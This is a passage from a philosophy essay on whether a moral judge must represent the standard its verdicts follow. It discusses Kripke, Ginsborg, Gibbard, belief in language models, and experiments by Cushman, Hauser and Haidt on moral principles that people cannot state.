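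She could answer that she was disposed all along to call such things mean, just as the adder was disposed to say 125. Kripke makes three objections to this move. First, a person's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to take in, whereas addition covers them all. Second, people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a habit of forgetting to carry does not make the result the right sum. Third, a disposition determines what someone will say but not what she should say. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, assumes that a suitable notion of disposition can deal with the first two objections. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even though it fails to do so in a saturated solution, and a tired adder may likewise fail to show her disposition. But the third objection survives, because nobody says that the undissolved salt did something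 it ought not to have done.

Kripke also considers the view that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state that can't be reduced to anything else. He admits that this view may be irrefutable, but he calls it desperate because it leaves the nature of the state mysterious.

### A child who says "42"

Kripke assumes that the adder is entitled to say "I should answer 125" only if she can first establish what she meant by "plus." Ginsborg rejects this assumption, which she thinks Kripke's other critics had missed. She separates the question of what the adder should say given what she meant from the question of what the adder should say given how she has used the word so far. Ginsborg thinks the second can be answered without answering the first.

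Ginsborg's main example is a child who can recite numerals into the hundreds and has just learned to count by twos. When she says "42" after "40," an adult asks whether she shouldn't have said "43." If she learned the series through addition problems, she can reply that 40 and 2 make 42. But she may have learned it by listening to others and following along, as most children learn to count by ones. In that case, she might not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" or know what saying 42 after 40 has in common with saying 40 after 38. Ginsborg finds it plausible that the child would still be puzzled by the adult's suggestion and would insist that 42 comes next, or belongs there. Ginsborg takes this reaction at face value. The child finds 42 appropriate to what she has said before, and she doesn't need to recognize a rule that it fits in order to find it appropriate. Ginsborg calls this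 kind of appropriateness primitive normativity.

Other examples don't involve numbers. A child who does not yet have the concept green puts a green spoon in the box with the other green things, and feels that it belongs there and the blue spoon does not. In the later paper, Ginsborg turns to more basic cases, a baby learning to clap whenever an adult claps and people looking along a pointing finger toward its tip rather than back toward the wrist.

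On Ginsborg's resulting account, a person means plus if she is disposed to answer with the sum and, each time, takes her answer to be appropriate in light of her earlier answers. This allows for error. If she forgets to carry and says 115, she has failed to give the answer she is disposed to regard as appropriate, whereas the salt has no response it regards as appropriate. The regress doesn't start either, because she consults nothing and finds each answer fitting as the question comes up. Since there is no limit to the questions she could answer in this way, she can be disposed to regard infinitely many answers as correct without having represented them all.

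Ginsborg says that a child's grasp of the rule "add two" consists in the skill of reliably counting by twos, together with a sense that each step fits, and that this grasp could not have guided the child to the skill.

Apart from the reply to Kripke, her main reason for this order concerns learning. If a child had to grasp "add two" before she could count by twos, she could not come to grasp it by counting by twos. Wittgenstein seems to have thought of the exercises as laying a substratum for the meaning of rules. Jerry Fodor drew the opposite conclusion from similar considerations. To learn the concept green, he thought, a child would have to test the hypothesis that it applies to green things, which she could not entertain without already having the concept. He concluded that nobody learns such concepts. An opponent of unrepresented standards could therefore say that children represent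 the rule from the start, but would have to accept that they acquire concepts as ordinary as green in some way other than learning.

Ginsborg does not extend her idea from counting to morals, but its origin in Immanuel Kant's theory of beauty makes the extension natural. According to Kant, a person who finds a thing beautiful thinks everyone ought to respond as she does, but she does not base this claim on any concept or criterion that the thing satisfies. A judgment of beauty, like a moral judgment, is an evaluation. The girl who calls the imitated stammer mean may be in a similar position. The imitation strikes her as belonging with the hitting and the name-calling, but she may be unable to say what they have in common.

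Moral cases also bring out a weakness in Ginsborg's account. She considers an abnormal child who finds 43 just as fitting after 40 as other children find 42. She answers that 42 is simply the appropriate number, and that we can stay confident of this while accepting that somebody might feel otherwise. She compares Bernard Williams's view that people may keep their basic ethical principles even though no neutral argument defeats the alternatives. Her answer is easy to accept for numbers, since almost no child is drawn to 43. People disagree much more often about what is cruel or fair, which makes it less comfortable to say that one side just has the right intuition. This problem concerns which side is correct, though, and both sides can still hold their verdicts.

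### Is the child any better than a parrot?

A trained parrot says "green" when it sees something green, partly because of its training and partly because of its innate tendency to extend that training in one way and not another. Even if everything in its lessons was green, opaque and inedible, a typical parrot will still say "green" to a translucent green cup or a green apple. Ginsborg thinks the same two factors explain why the child says 42. On this account, the child finds 42 appropriate because her natural dispositions lead her to say it, rather than saying it because she finds it appropriate.

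This makes the sense of fit seem to contribute nothing. Suppose an engineer gives the toy judge a lamp labeled "appropriate" that lights up with every verdict. The lamp would accompany the verdicts as reliably as the child's feeling accompanies her counting, but nobody would conclude that the toy had acquired a standard. Ginsborg can answer that the lamp is not aware of anything. She holds that we have to accept the attitude of taking a response to be appropriate without reducing it to something simpler. But then she has named the difference between the child and the parrot without explaining it. She also grants that she can't definitively rule out the view that the child has only feelings with no normative content, such as pleasure at the prospect of an adult's approval.

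Unlike the lamp, the child resists the suggestion of 43 and is puzzled by it. She will also eventually acquire the concept green from sorting the spoons. Ginsborg argues that merely discriminating green things would not give her the concept, whereas seeing them as belonging together might. A parrot could learn to squawk at blue spoons, so no single reaction shows that the child's sense of fit is more than a label added afterwards, but her reactions as a whole give some reason to think it is.

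Ginsborg denies that the child is following even a very general rule, such as "do the same as before." On her account, a child learns the word "same" through exercises in matching colors and continuing patterns, so the child must be able to find steps in those exercises fitting before having the concept. To follow the rule, the child would also need to know that the situation calls for doing the same.

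Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, turns that last point around by arguing that knowing that a move fits isn't enough either, because a game could require each move to stand out from the ones before. His larger complaint is that Ginsborg gives two conflicting descriptions of the child. She says the child has no conception at all of what her latest step shares with the earlier ones, but also that the child thinks 42 fits what she has been doing, which sounds like a conception of what she has been doing, if a very limited one.

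Thornton argues that Ginsborg has to rely on the case of the first child. Her reply to Kripke works only if the appropriateness of 42 is independent of anything the child previously had in mind, since the sceptic can reinterpret whatever that was. Julia Tanney has defended something close to this view. She says that the judges of a Rubik's Cube contest would not withhold the prize from someone who produced a solved cube without ever having conceived the rules. Thornton thinks that this erases the difference between following a rule and happening to accord with one. Unless the child has some idea of what she is trying to do, and so of what it would be to fail, the standard for her performance comes entirely from outside her, as it does for the parrot.

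Thornton prefers the second child, who has what he calls a local conception. She can't state the rule, but she can show it by pointing, giving examples and saying that this one goes with those. Her conception may also be local in its reach. It might cover the bright greens of toys but leave her baffled by green glass or a very dark green, or it might stop applying somewhere beyond 100. Thornton sees this as a step towards the full concept, and also as an answer to Fodor, since a child can compare the adults' word "green" with something she already has. But Kripke's sceptic can attack the local conception like any other, because a handful of examples fits many rules, so Thornton needs a separate answer to the sceptic, such as McDowell's.

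That drawback matters less here than it does to Ginsborg, because Kripke's sceptic threatens represented standards just as much as unrepresented ones. If no fact makes it true that a person means plus, then a judge who has written down her principles means nothing by them either. We can therefore set the sceptic aside when asking whether holding a standard requires representing it. Thornton's child then seems the more believable of the two, since it is hard to picture a child who insists that 42 belongs after 40 but has no idea what she is doing.

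But Thornton's child represents something. Applied to the girl and the word "mean", his view gives her a conception made up of remembered cases, which she can produce when asked but which give her no criterion for settling new ones. She may not know what to say about something unlike any of them, such as a lie told to spare a friend's feelings, and then she has no standard for such cases yet. If she answers at once, something beyond her conception has decided the matter. Thornton's argument gives a reason to think that a judge needs some conception of what she is doing, but it does not show that this conception must contain the weights behind her verdicts.

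### How far the regress reaches

People often draw too strong a conclusion from the regress argument. If it succeeds against McDowell, it shows that a judge must apply some standards she does not represent. It does not follow that she could apply any given standard without representing it. Similarly, a dictionary without circular definitions must use some words it does not define, but this does not justify leaving "cruelty" undefined.

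The version of the toy judge with a stored table of weights illustrates the gap. Its circuits read the table, but nothing in it states how to do so. The regress therefore ends with the reading process, even though the weights are fully encoded. A philosopher who holds that nobody can believe an act is wrong without grasping a moral standard can accept all of this. She will say that what goes unrepresented is something more basic, such as how a person draws a conclusion from premises or applies an ordinary word to a new case, and that the person must still have the moral standard itself in mind.

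Ginsborg's examples show more than the regress does, because the standard that goes unrepresented in them is the one at issue, the standard for counting by twos or for using "green." But Ginsborg grants that some mechanism in the child's head may contain a representation of the rule "add two." She denies only that the child could appeal to it, since the child has no access to it. Her account is therefore about what a person grasps, and it leaves open whether the person's brain encodes the standard.

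She also exempts standards that people adopt by stipulation. Someone who decides that a star will stand for quus, and calculates with it, will not feel that 5 is the natural continuation of their earlier answers. They have to go by the definition. Some moral and legal standards are like that. A magistrate who applies a new statute on its first day has no earlier verdicts under it to continue from, and can't apply it without knowing what it says. Children seem to learn "mean" and "unfair" much more the way they learn "green", from cases, and the argument from unrepresented standards has its best chance with verdicts of that kind.

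## How the answer depends on what kind of state a normative belief is

The girl calls the imitated stammer mean, but whether she can believe this without representing her standard depends partly on what it is to believe it. If the belief is a representation in her head, it may well leave the standard out. If it consists in accepting a norm, she can't have the belief without the norm. So a third position is that the question has no single answer until we say what kind of state a normative belief is. It might be an internal representation, the acceptance of a norm or plan, a pattern of dispositions, or whatever we would ascribe to a creature on the best interpretation of it.

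### Representations and dispositions

In a conference talk summarized in PhAI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025), Andre Curtis-Trudel and Preston Lennon examine the view that having a belief means having an internal representation with the right content. On this view, the girl's representation would have the content that imitating the stammer was mean. That content is about the act and leaves out how much weight she gives to harm, so her standard isn't part of the verdict's content. She might also have a general belief, such as that hurting people for fun is mean, whose content would be a standard, but the account doesn't require her to have this second belief. She doesn't need a self-description either, since neither belief is about her.

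The account still has to explain what gives a representation normative content. If something in the girl's head responds to exactly the acts that adults scold, it is unclear whether its content is "this is mean" or "adults scold this." Perhaps it means "mean" only because it is connected to general beliefs about cruelty and hurt feelings, as Davidson's holism suggests. If so, she can't have the verdict without representing some standards. If the content comes instead from how she learned the word, she might have the verdict without those beliefs.

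Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, argues that facts about belief depend entirely on actual and potential behavior and conscious experience, plus transitional cognitive states that he ultimately explains in the same terms. Deep internal structure doesn't matter. On this account, the girl believes the imitation was mean if she is disposed to protest, to feel indignant, and to conclude that the boy owes his classmate an apology. Her standard is only a pattern in these reactions, which might grow much stronger with more harm but only slightly stronger with more deceit. Being disposed to describe herself correctly is at most one disposition among many, so she can have the belief without it.

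The toy judge has almost none of these dispositions, since it does nothing after it outputs "unacceptable." A language model has more of them, because it can recommend an apology or soften a cruel message. Schwitzgebel thinks a focus on behavior suggests that language models may soon have beliefs, or perhaps already do, though the question is more complicated if belief also requires consciousness.

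### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

Expressivists deny that normative judgments represent the world. Köhler (2017), in *Expressivism, Belief, and All That*, describes such judgments as states that motivate action. This seems to imply that there are no normative beliefs, as expressivists traditionally concluded. But some now reply that a state is a belief, in the ordinary and undemanding sense, if people conventionally express it by asserting a sentence that can be true or false. A sentence can be true or false if it has declarative form and enough norms govern its use, as is the case with "Mocking him was mean."

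Köhler also proposes how such a belief could have content without representing anything. He borrows Wilfrid Sellars's idea that a clause beginning with "that" works as an example. When someone says that "Heinrich ist ein Imker" means that Heinrich is a beekeeper, they use the English sentence as a sample and say that the German one shares its relevant properties. "She believes that mocking is wrong" can likewise identify her state by example. If this is right, the report can be true even if nothing in her head has the form of the sentence "mocking is wrong."

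Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) describes the motivating state more fully. According to Gibbard, to judge an act morally wrong is roughly to accept norms under which the person who did it should feel guilty and others should feel angry. Someone who accepts a norm is ready to avow it in open discussion, where others can demand consistency, and tends to let such discussion guide what they do and feel. A habit of conforming to the norm is not enough. A norm can also move someone who doesn't accept it, or who thinks that other norms outweigh it. Gibbard describes that person as being in the grip of the norm.

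Gibbard illustrates this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told each subject to give a man stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the subjects didn't know that. In the first published experiment, 26 of 40 subjects continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts, and many were visibly distressed. Gibbard suggests that such subjects accepted norms against continuing, but continued because they were in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperation, which serve people well in ordinary life.

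Gibbard's reading fits the subjects' distress, but their pressing the switches can't confirm it. A subject who thought the research mattered more than the man's pain would have pressed the same switches, and would have accepted the norm he obeyed. To tell the two kinds of subject apart, we would need to know what each would say and stand by in a free discussion.

On Gibbard's account, a person who accepts no norm against hurting people doesn't believe "You shouldn't hurt people just because someone tells you to," so the standard is part of the belief. But someone who avows this belief is saying how to act, not describing herself, as she would be if she said "I care more about pain than about obedience." Milgram's subjects might well have predicted that they would stop. They would have been wrong about themselves, but they could still have believed that they ought to stop.

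Requiring a believer to be able to avow the norm adds something to the dispositional account, but less than it seems to. The girl may readily avow "You shouldn't make fun of how people talk" without ever having avowed a view on how harm compares with deceit. Her verdicts might even follow a standard she would reject. If her use of "mean" depends on what gets children into trouble, that standard guides her verdicts even though she accepts a different one.

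A dispositional account probably implies that Milgram's subjects only partly believed they ought to stop, because they were disposed both to protest and to press the switch. Gibbard, by contrast, gives more authority to what people would avow. This difference matters for studying language models, because a model may also condemn an act when asked about it and then carry it out as part of a task.

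### How an interpretationist can be an expressivist

Interpretationists hold that to have a belief is to be interpretable as having it. *Interpretative expressivism* (Brown 2021) starts from Daniel Dennett's version of this view. Suppose we see Meredith running across Covent Garden. We explain this by saying that she wants to see *La Traviata* and believes it is about to start. Since she hasn't collected her ticket, we predict she will go to the box office first. According to Dennett, she has a belief if the most predictive interpretation of her as a rational agent includes it. Whether she has the belief is an objective matter, because the predictions depend on real patterns in her behavior.

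We can predict when an alarm clock will ring from knowing what it is for, so we don't need to ascribe beliefs to it. We don't need to ascribe them to the toy judge either, because adding that it believes harm is wrong doesn't improve the predictions we get from its formula.

Expressivism seems a poor fit here, because we usually think of beliefs as representing the world. Brown replies that on Dennett's view no belief is intrinsically representational. When Brown believes that Tibbles the cat is on the mat, he represents the cat only implicitly, through his dispositions and his ability to tell things apart. Normative beliefs may involve other dispositions, such as doing what a norm prescribes, assenting to it in discussion, and feeling the right way about people who break it. The same general norms of rationality make both kinds of state beliefs, but only the belief about Tibbles represents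 how things are.

Brown describes the contents of these beliefs using a model from Gibbard. A factual belief rules out some ways the world could be and leaves others open, so its content can be a set of possible worlds. The model adds systems of norms, which each specify what to do, think or feel in any conceivable circumstance. The content of a belief is then a set of pairs (w, n), where w is a world and n is a system of norms.

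The toy judge's formula gives a small example. In world w₁, a boy mocked a child (harm 1, deceit 0). In w₂, he told a harmless lie (harm 0, deceit 1). System n₁ is the judge's formula, under which the mocking is wrong and the lie is not. System n₂ swaps the two weights, which reverses both verdicts. Pairing each world with each system gives four pairs, and each of these beliefs is compatible with two of them.

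| Belief | Pairs it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The boy mocked the child | (w₁, n₁), (w₁, n₂) |
| Harm counts for more than deceit | (w₁, n₁), (w₂, n₁) |
| The boy did wrong | (w₁, n₁), (w₂, n₂) |

Someone who believes that the boy mocked the child and that harm counts for more rules out every pair except (w₁, n₁). The boy did wrong at that pair, so the two beliefs entail that he did wrong. This helps expressivists with the Frege–Geach problem. A person who says "If mocking is wrong, then getting your brother to mock is wrong" need not disapprove of anything, yet can reason from that sentence. In the model, logical words work on sets of pairs just as they work on sets of worlds.

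The example also shows that a verdict can rule out some systems of norms without singling one out. A woman who knows that the boy mocked the child and thinks he did wrong has ruled out n₂. But if we add a system n₃ that forbids harm and ignores deceit, her verdict fits both n₁ and n₃. Her self-descriptions, by contrast, depend only on w, since how she weighs harm in a given world is the same whichever system of norms we pair with it.

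For an interpretationist, the standard is a pattern in what the believer does and says that an interpreter can express as a content. The believer's self-descriptions are part of the evidence, but the interpreter may have to treat some of them as mistakes to reach the best interpretation.

### Conditions for belief in a language model

An inquiry into whether a language model has beliefs can start from its behavior or its internal states. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) examines both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. An interpretationist can start from behavior. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss examples in which models use new names for new things. Beliefs and intentions could explain these examples, which would be hard to explain if models only transmitted human text,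 as a photocopier does.

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein start from the inside in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They accept that on many accounts beliefs don't require internal representations. But they think a model's behavior is limited evidence, while researchers can read and alter all of its hidden states. They therefore look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. The tag counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions:

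- Accuracy requires the tag to be mostly right about claims that the model should know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success.
- Coherence requires it to respect logic and paraphrase. If the model tags "Paris is in France" as true, it should tag "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity requires that one method of reading the tag work across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
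- Use requires the model to rely on the tag. For example, if researchers push "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false and the model then recommends a newspaper for the rain, that is evidence of use.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe tracks truth. Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that had been over 80 percent accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes had apparently picked up something that merely coincided with truth on the original sentences.

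Accuracy is also the hardest condition to apply to normative beliefs. Testing it requires claims whose truth is settled, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude sentences such as "humans have free will." Many moral claims would have to be excluded for the same reason. A researcher could keep only the least disputed ones, such as "torturing a child for fun is wrong," but for those, the true answer is also the one nearly everyone gives. With factual claims, she can separate truth from common opinion by adding popular misconceptions. To do the same with moral claims, she would need true ones that most people reject, and few people would accept her judgment that they were true.

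The reason for requiring accuracy is weaker here too. True beliefs about geography help a model predict text about geography. Descriptive knowledge of what people condemn helps it predict moral talk, so a representation of "people condemn this" could explain the model's success without any representation of "this is wrong." An expressivist would add that a normative belief doesn't track a fact at all.

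We could set accuracy aside for moral claims and rely on the other three conditions. We can test coherence without an answer key by checking whether a model that tags "mocking is wrong" as true also tags "mocking is permissible" as false. Uniformity might connect moral claims to factual ones. If a truth direction found with sentences about cities also sorted moral sentences, and steering along it changed the model's advice, that would be good evidence that the model treats moral claims as true or false. But Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity even for facts, because the direction seems to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

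If the factual direction failed to sort moral sentences, that would count against normative belief on the representational account, at least if a belief needs a single truth tag. But an expressivist might have expected the failure, since she thinks moral and factual judgments have different functions. If the direction did sort moral sentences, that would be evidence only about verdicts, because a model could tag "mocking is wrong" as true without encoding how much weight to give harm.

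Curtis-Trudel and Lennon argue that neither probing nor intervention studies have found belief representations of the relevant sort in state-of-the-art models. Their claim is about the evidence so far, and they offer it as a guide for further research.

### Do the norms of belief exclude language models?

A more general argument would rule out every kind of belief in language models. Many philosophers think belief has a norm of truth, which on one formulation permits you to believe something only if it is true. Some add that nothing counts as a believer unless such norms govern it. In *AI, LLMs, and the Normativity of Belief* (2026), Camila Hernandez Flowerman distinguishes views on which belief has no norm from two kinds of account on which it has one. On "mere constitutivist" accounts, belief has a norm only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, while on normativist accounts the norm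 has more force. Flowerman argues that if an account of either kind is correct, the structure of language models makes them incapable of belief.

One might support that conclusion by pointing out that a model is trained to predict text, and it can predict a false sentence perfectly well. Herrmann and Levinstein answer this argument, though they do not respond to Flowerman's paper. They note that evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people still track the truth in some domains. A model might similarly track truth because doing so helps it predict text. This is a good answer to an argument that rests only on the training objective. But a normativist can reply that a system can track the truth without being subject to a norm of truth, as a fuel gauge does when it tracks the fuel level.

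In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the capacity to track and adapt to linguistic norms, from norm-responsibility, a reflexive capacity to own one's commitments. Leighton credits language models with norm-sensitivity. Flowerman's conclusion is hard to defend if belief requires only norm-sensitivity, but much more plausible if belief requires norm-responsibility. Accepting a norm, in Gibbard's sense, seems to involve norm-responsibility, because someone who avows a norm in discussion has to answer for its consistency with her other views.

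Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, rejects the idea that belief has a distinctive norm. On his view, someone who has a false belief about the number of blades of grass on his lawn has done nothing wrong if it makes no difference to him whether he is right. Papineau compares him to a chess player who has no stake in winning and whose opponent would be badly distressed to lose. Moving the queen may be the best move, but it doesn't follow that the player ought to make it. If Papineau is right, normativism is false. Mere constitutivism may still be true, because he argues only that nothing prescriptive follows from any sense in which norms constitute belief. His view therefore removes only part of the case against beliefs in language models.

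Models might also think without being rational. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue on grounds of rationality that language models do not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that this argument fails, and that if models think at all, they probably do so purely by association. Such a model might go from mocking to "wrong" the way a person goes from a tune to its words. It would reach verdicts of a sort, but it would not meet Boghossian's condition on inference, because it would not take the child's hurt to support them.

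The dispute is still open, but investigators can study a model's standards if they say which account they are using. A probe that decodes "wrong" from a hidden state is central evidence on the representational account but hardly matters on the dispositional one. An expressivist who thinks of normative judgments as plans would care more about whether a model has anything like intentions. The philosopher Iwan Williams, interviewed in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, looks for representations with features such as a directive function and a role in planning.

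| Account of normative belief | Where the standard is | Is a self-description required? | What to look for in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation with normative content | In the content of a further, general belief, if the model has one | No | A hidden state that means "this is wrong" rather than "people condemn this" and that shapes the output, then a separate one for the standard |
| Acceptance of a norm or plan | Part of what the state is | No, but on Gibbard's version the model must be able to avow the norm | Avowals that stay consistent under challenge and guide conduct, and cases where another norm drives conduct against them |
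| Pattern of dispositions | Only in the pattern | No | How verdicts, advice and actions change across graded cases |
| State ascribed by the best interpretation | In the pattern, which an interpreter expresses as a content | No, and those the model gives may be false | The set of beliefs and aims that best predicts its new verdicts, actions and statements |

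## People who judge by principles they cannot state

None of these accounts requires people to describe themselves correctly, so all of them allow for people who judge by a standard they can't state. To find out whether such people exist, a researcher has to establish which standard someone follows before asking whether they can state it.

### Evan, Jeff, Frank and Dennis

*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) uses pairs of stories that differ in one respect. In four of the stories, one man dies and five people survive. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a moving boxcar, and the man's body slows it before it reaches five people. Jeff could pull a lever to keep the man from falling, but doesn't. Frank pushes the man off with his hands. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar to a side track, and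 as a side effect the lever drops a man in its way. Evan differs from Jeff in acting, from Frank in not touching the man, and from Dennis in using the man's fall to save the five.

The experiment had 18 such pairs, six for each of three principles: harm by action is worse than harm by omission, harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect, and harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. On a website, 332 volunteers, a quarter of whom had some formal education in moral philosophy, rated the acts from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The average ratings differed significantly in the predicted direction for 17 of the 18 pairs, the exception being a contact pair.

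Cushman and colleagues then showed subjects, side by side, some of the pairs of stories they had judged in line with a principle, and asked them to explain the difference in their ratings. The researchers counted a justification as sufficient if it cited any factual difference between the stories that could account for the two ratings. The table gives the share of 526 justifications in each category, and one justification could fall into several.

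| The subject's justification | Action or omission | Intended or foreseen | Contact or no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited a difference that accounts for the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Cited a principle that does not account for them | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Claimed a mistake or assumed facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

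Subjects relied on the principle under test in 95 percent of the sufficient justifications, so the first row is roughly the share of subjects who stated that principle. Most people could state the action principle, though they may have worked it out only when they saw the two stories together. The intention principle is the better candidate for a standard that people follow but cannot state.

Some of these subjects may have had no principle to state. In five of the six intention pairs, the average ratings differed by only half a point or less, so some people may have rated one story lower on a whim or by accident, in which case "I must have clicked the wrong button" would be true. Cushman and colleagues partly answer this worry by arguing that if such excuses were true, they should be equally common for all three principles. Subjects gave them after 9 percent of the intention pairs they judged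 but only 5 percent of the action pairs. The principles also still differed after a statistical correction for the size of the rating differences.

### The principle of double effect

The intention principle, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, holds that harming someone for a greater good may be permissible if the harm is a foreseen side effect, but not if it is the necessary means. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) tested it on about 5,000 visitors to the same website in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*. In one story, Denise turns a runaway train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In another, Frank shoves a heavy man in front of the train. Eighty-nine percent of subjects said Denise's act was permissible, and 11 percent said Frank's was.

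Those stories differ in several ways, so the researchers also wrote a more closely matched pair. Ned and Oscar each throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track where a man is standing. In Ned's story, the man's body slows the train and gives the five time to escape. In Oscar's, a heavy object behind the man slows the train instead. Among people who judged one of these stories first, 56 percent said Ned's act was permissible and 72 percent said Oscar's was. The difference appeared in all sixteen subgroups large enough to test, including people with and without exposure to moral philosophy.

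Few subjects could explain why they judged such cases differently. The researchers examined the justifications of 597 people who had judged Denise's act permissible but not Frank's. They discarded 267 that were blank or added assumptions, such as that a man's body can't stop a train. Of the rest, 30 percent were sufficient. The figure was 41 percent for people who had read moral philosophy and 27 percent for the others.

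Only about 6 percent of people who saw both Ned's and Oscar's stories in one session judged them differently, so Hauser and colleagues had to contact people again, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 now judged Oscar's act permissible but not Ned's. The researchers discarded every justification that either coder thought should be excluded, which left 23, and three of those were sufficient.

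That last result is weak evidence because the sample is tiny and some of the 68 may have changed their minds over five months. The comparison between 56 and 72 percent is firmer, since it involves separate groups and thousands of people. It implies that at least 16 in 100 would permit Oscar's act but not Ned's if they judged each story on its own. Yet almost everyone treats the two alike when judging them together. Perhaps people want to look consistent, or perhaps they see the difference and decide that it doesn't matter. In either case, this is an odd way for people to treat a standard they accept.

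Korsgaard can accept that many verdicts arise before any reflection, because her argument was about what gives an impulse its authority. Hauser and colleagues nonetheless list her among the writers who think moral judgments come from conscious reasoning. Their findings are also compatible with Boghossian's condition, which requires only that a subject take something about Ned's act to count against it. The experimenters asked for more than this when they asked what separates Ned's act from Oscar's. The findings do count against anyone who thinks that a person must be able to state the standard her verdicts follow.

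### Is there a moral principle there at all?

Hauser and colleagues think people possess the principle of double effect, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, in much the way they possess grammar. Nobody says "more foolish than Joe's" to mean "more foolish than Joe is." Linguists explain this by a rule that the shortened "is" needs another word after it. Children obey the rule although nobody teaches it to them. Similarly, people might have this moral principle but be unable to find it by introspection.

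Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, call this the basic model and propose a derived model instead. Suppose John rolls a ball at some bowling pins, while Jane stands by and lets a ball roll into them. People may feel that John did more to cause the pins to fall, and perhaps that he intended it more, even if both wanted the pins to fall. If a child stands in place of the pins, John will look worse than Jane. People can reach that verdict without a moral rule about actions and omissions, because they need only condemn people for causing harm and see John as more of a cause.

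Suppose a separate device gives the toy judge its estimates of how much harm each agent caused: 1 when someone pushes a man off a bridge, but 0.6 when someone lets him fall. With no deceit involved, the toy's scores are 3 and 1.8, so it condemns the push but not the omission. An observer could predict both verdicts from the principle that actions are worse than omissions. But the toy has weights only for harm and deceit, and the device would treat a falling rock the same way.

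To test the derived model, Cushman and Young had to find out how people judge cause and intention when nothing moral is at stake, because moral disapproval distorts these judgments. In an earlier experiment by another psychologist, subjects thought a driver was more responsible for a crash if he had been hurrying home to hide cocaine rather than an anniversary present. So Cushman and Young rewrote the life-and-death stories as trivial ones. In one of the originals, Ed is rushing five sick people to the hospital, and a cord hanging from his car knocks a climber off a cliff. In the new version, he is driving to the theater, and the cord knocks a rock off the cliff. In the matching story about an omission, Jack could slow down so that his cord stops a falling rock, but he drives on.

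Twenty students judged the trivial stories and twenty others judged the originals. As intended, the first group saw no moral difference within the trivial pairs. But they still rated actions as much more causal than omissions, at 1.80 against 3.79 on a scale where 1 means the agent played a very large role. They also rated outcomes that someone used as a means as more intended than side effects, at 2.88 against 4.03 on a similar scale. So people draw both distinctions even when the only thing harmed is a rock, as the derived model predicts. Physical contact made no significant difference to either rating.

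Two larger experiments tested whether these judgments affect moral verdicts. In one, 500 people read about characters such as a burglar who knocks a barrel at a bystander to delay a policeman. Subjects thought harm as a means was worse than harm as a side effect even when the attempt to harm failed, but the distinction disappeared when the harm was an accident. The gap between actions and omissions showed the opposite trend, since it depends on someone having caused harm. In the final experiment, that gap was bigger when people judged how much punishment someone deserved than when they judged how wrong the act was. This fits the derived model, because punishment depends more on who caused the harm. Cushman and Young admit that subjects may also have been copying the law, which punishes harmful acts more often than harmful omissions.

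The rock stories provide most of the evidence here. The accident result would surprise a defender of the basic model less than one might expect, because harm that nobody planned isn't a means to anything, so a rule about means wouldn't apply to it.

If the derived model is right, the principle of double effect predicts people's verdicts, but people need not represent the principle, just as a chess program need not represent the aim in Dennett's remark that it wants its queen out early. The moral rule people use could be as simple as "it is wrong to intentionally cause harm," which almost anyone can state. A philosopher who thinks that normative belief requires a grasp of the standard can then say that people do grasp their moral standard, and that the complications come from how they perceive causes and intentions.

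But this doesn't explain why subjects said so little. "Evan meant the man to die and Dennis didn't" would presumably have been a sufficient justification, and it seems easy to write. Cushman and Young suggest that people may not believe it on reflection. They may explicitly hold that someone can bring about a side effect just as intentionally as a means, while their verdicts depend on a different sense of what is intended. If so, their verdicts don't follow from the rule they state combined with their considered view of intention. The standard they use still differs from the one they state, although the difference is in what counts as intended, which is a non-moral part of the standard.

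The derived model also fails to explain the effect of contact, which may come from an emotional response to hurting someone with one's own hands. Subjects often identified this influence and then rejected it. One wrote that pulling the lever had seemed more passive than pushing, "but that view is hard to justify now." In Gibbard's terms, he had been in the grip of a norm that he didn't accept. Korsgaard would say that his impulse had failed the test of reflection. He correctly described what had influenced his judgment, but a factor can influence someone's verdict without being part of what they believe about right and wrong.

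### Julie and Mark

The most famous evidence that people make moral judgments they cannot explain comes from an unpublished 2000 manuscript by Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues. They interviewed 31 students about several stories. In one, a brother and sister named Julie and Mark sleep together once on vacation. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students said this was wrong, the interviewer challenged their reasons, usually by pointing out that nobody had been harmed. The share of students who called the act acceptable rose from 20 percent at the start to 32 percent by the end. Many of the others could say only that they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and concluded that immediate revulsion had produced the verdict, with reasoning added afterwards.

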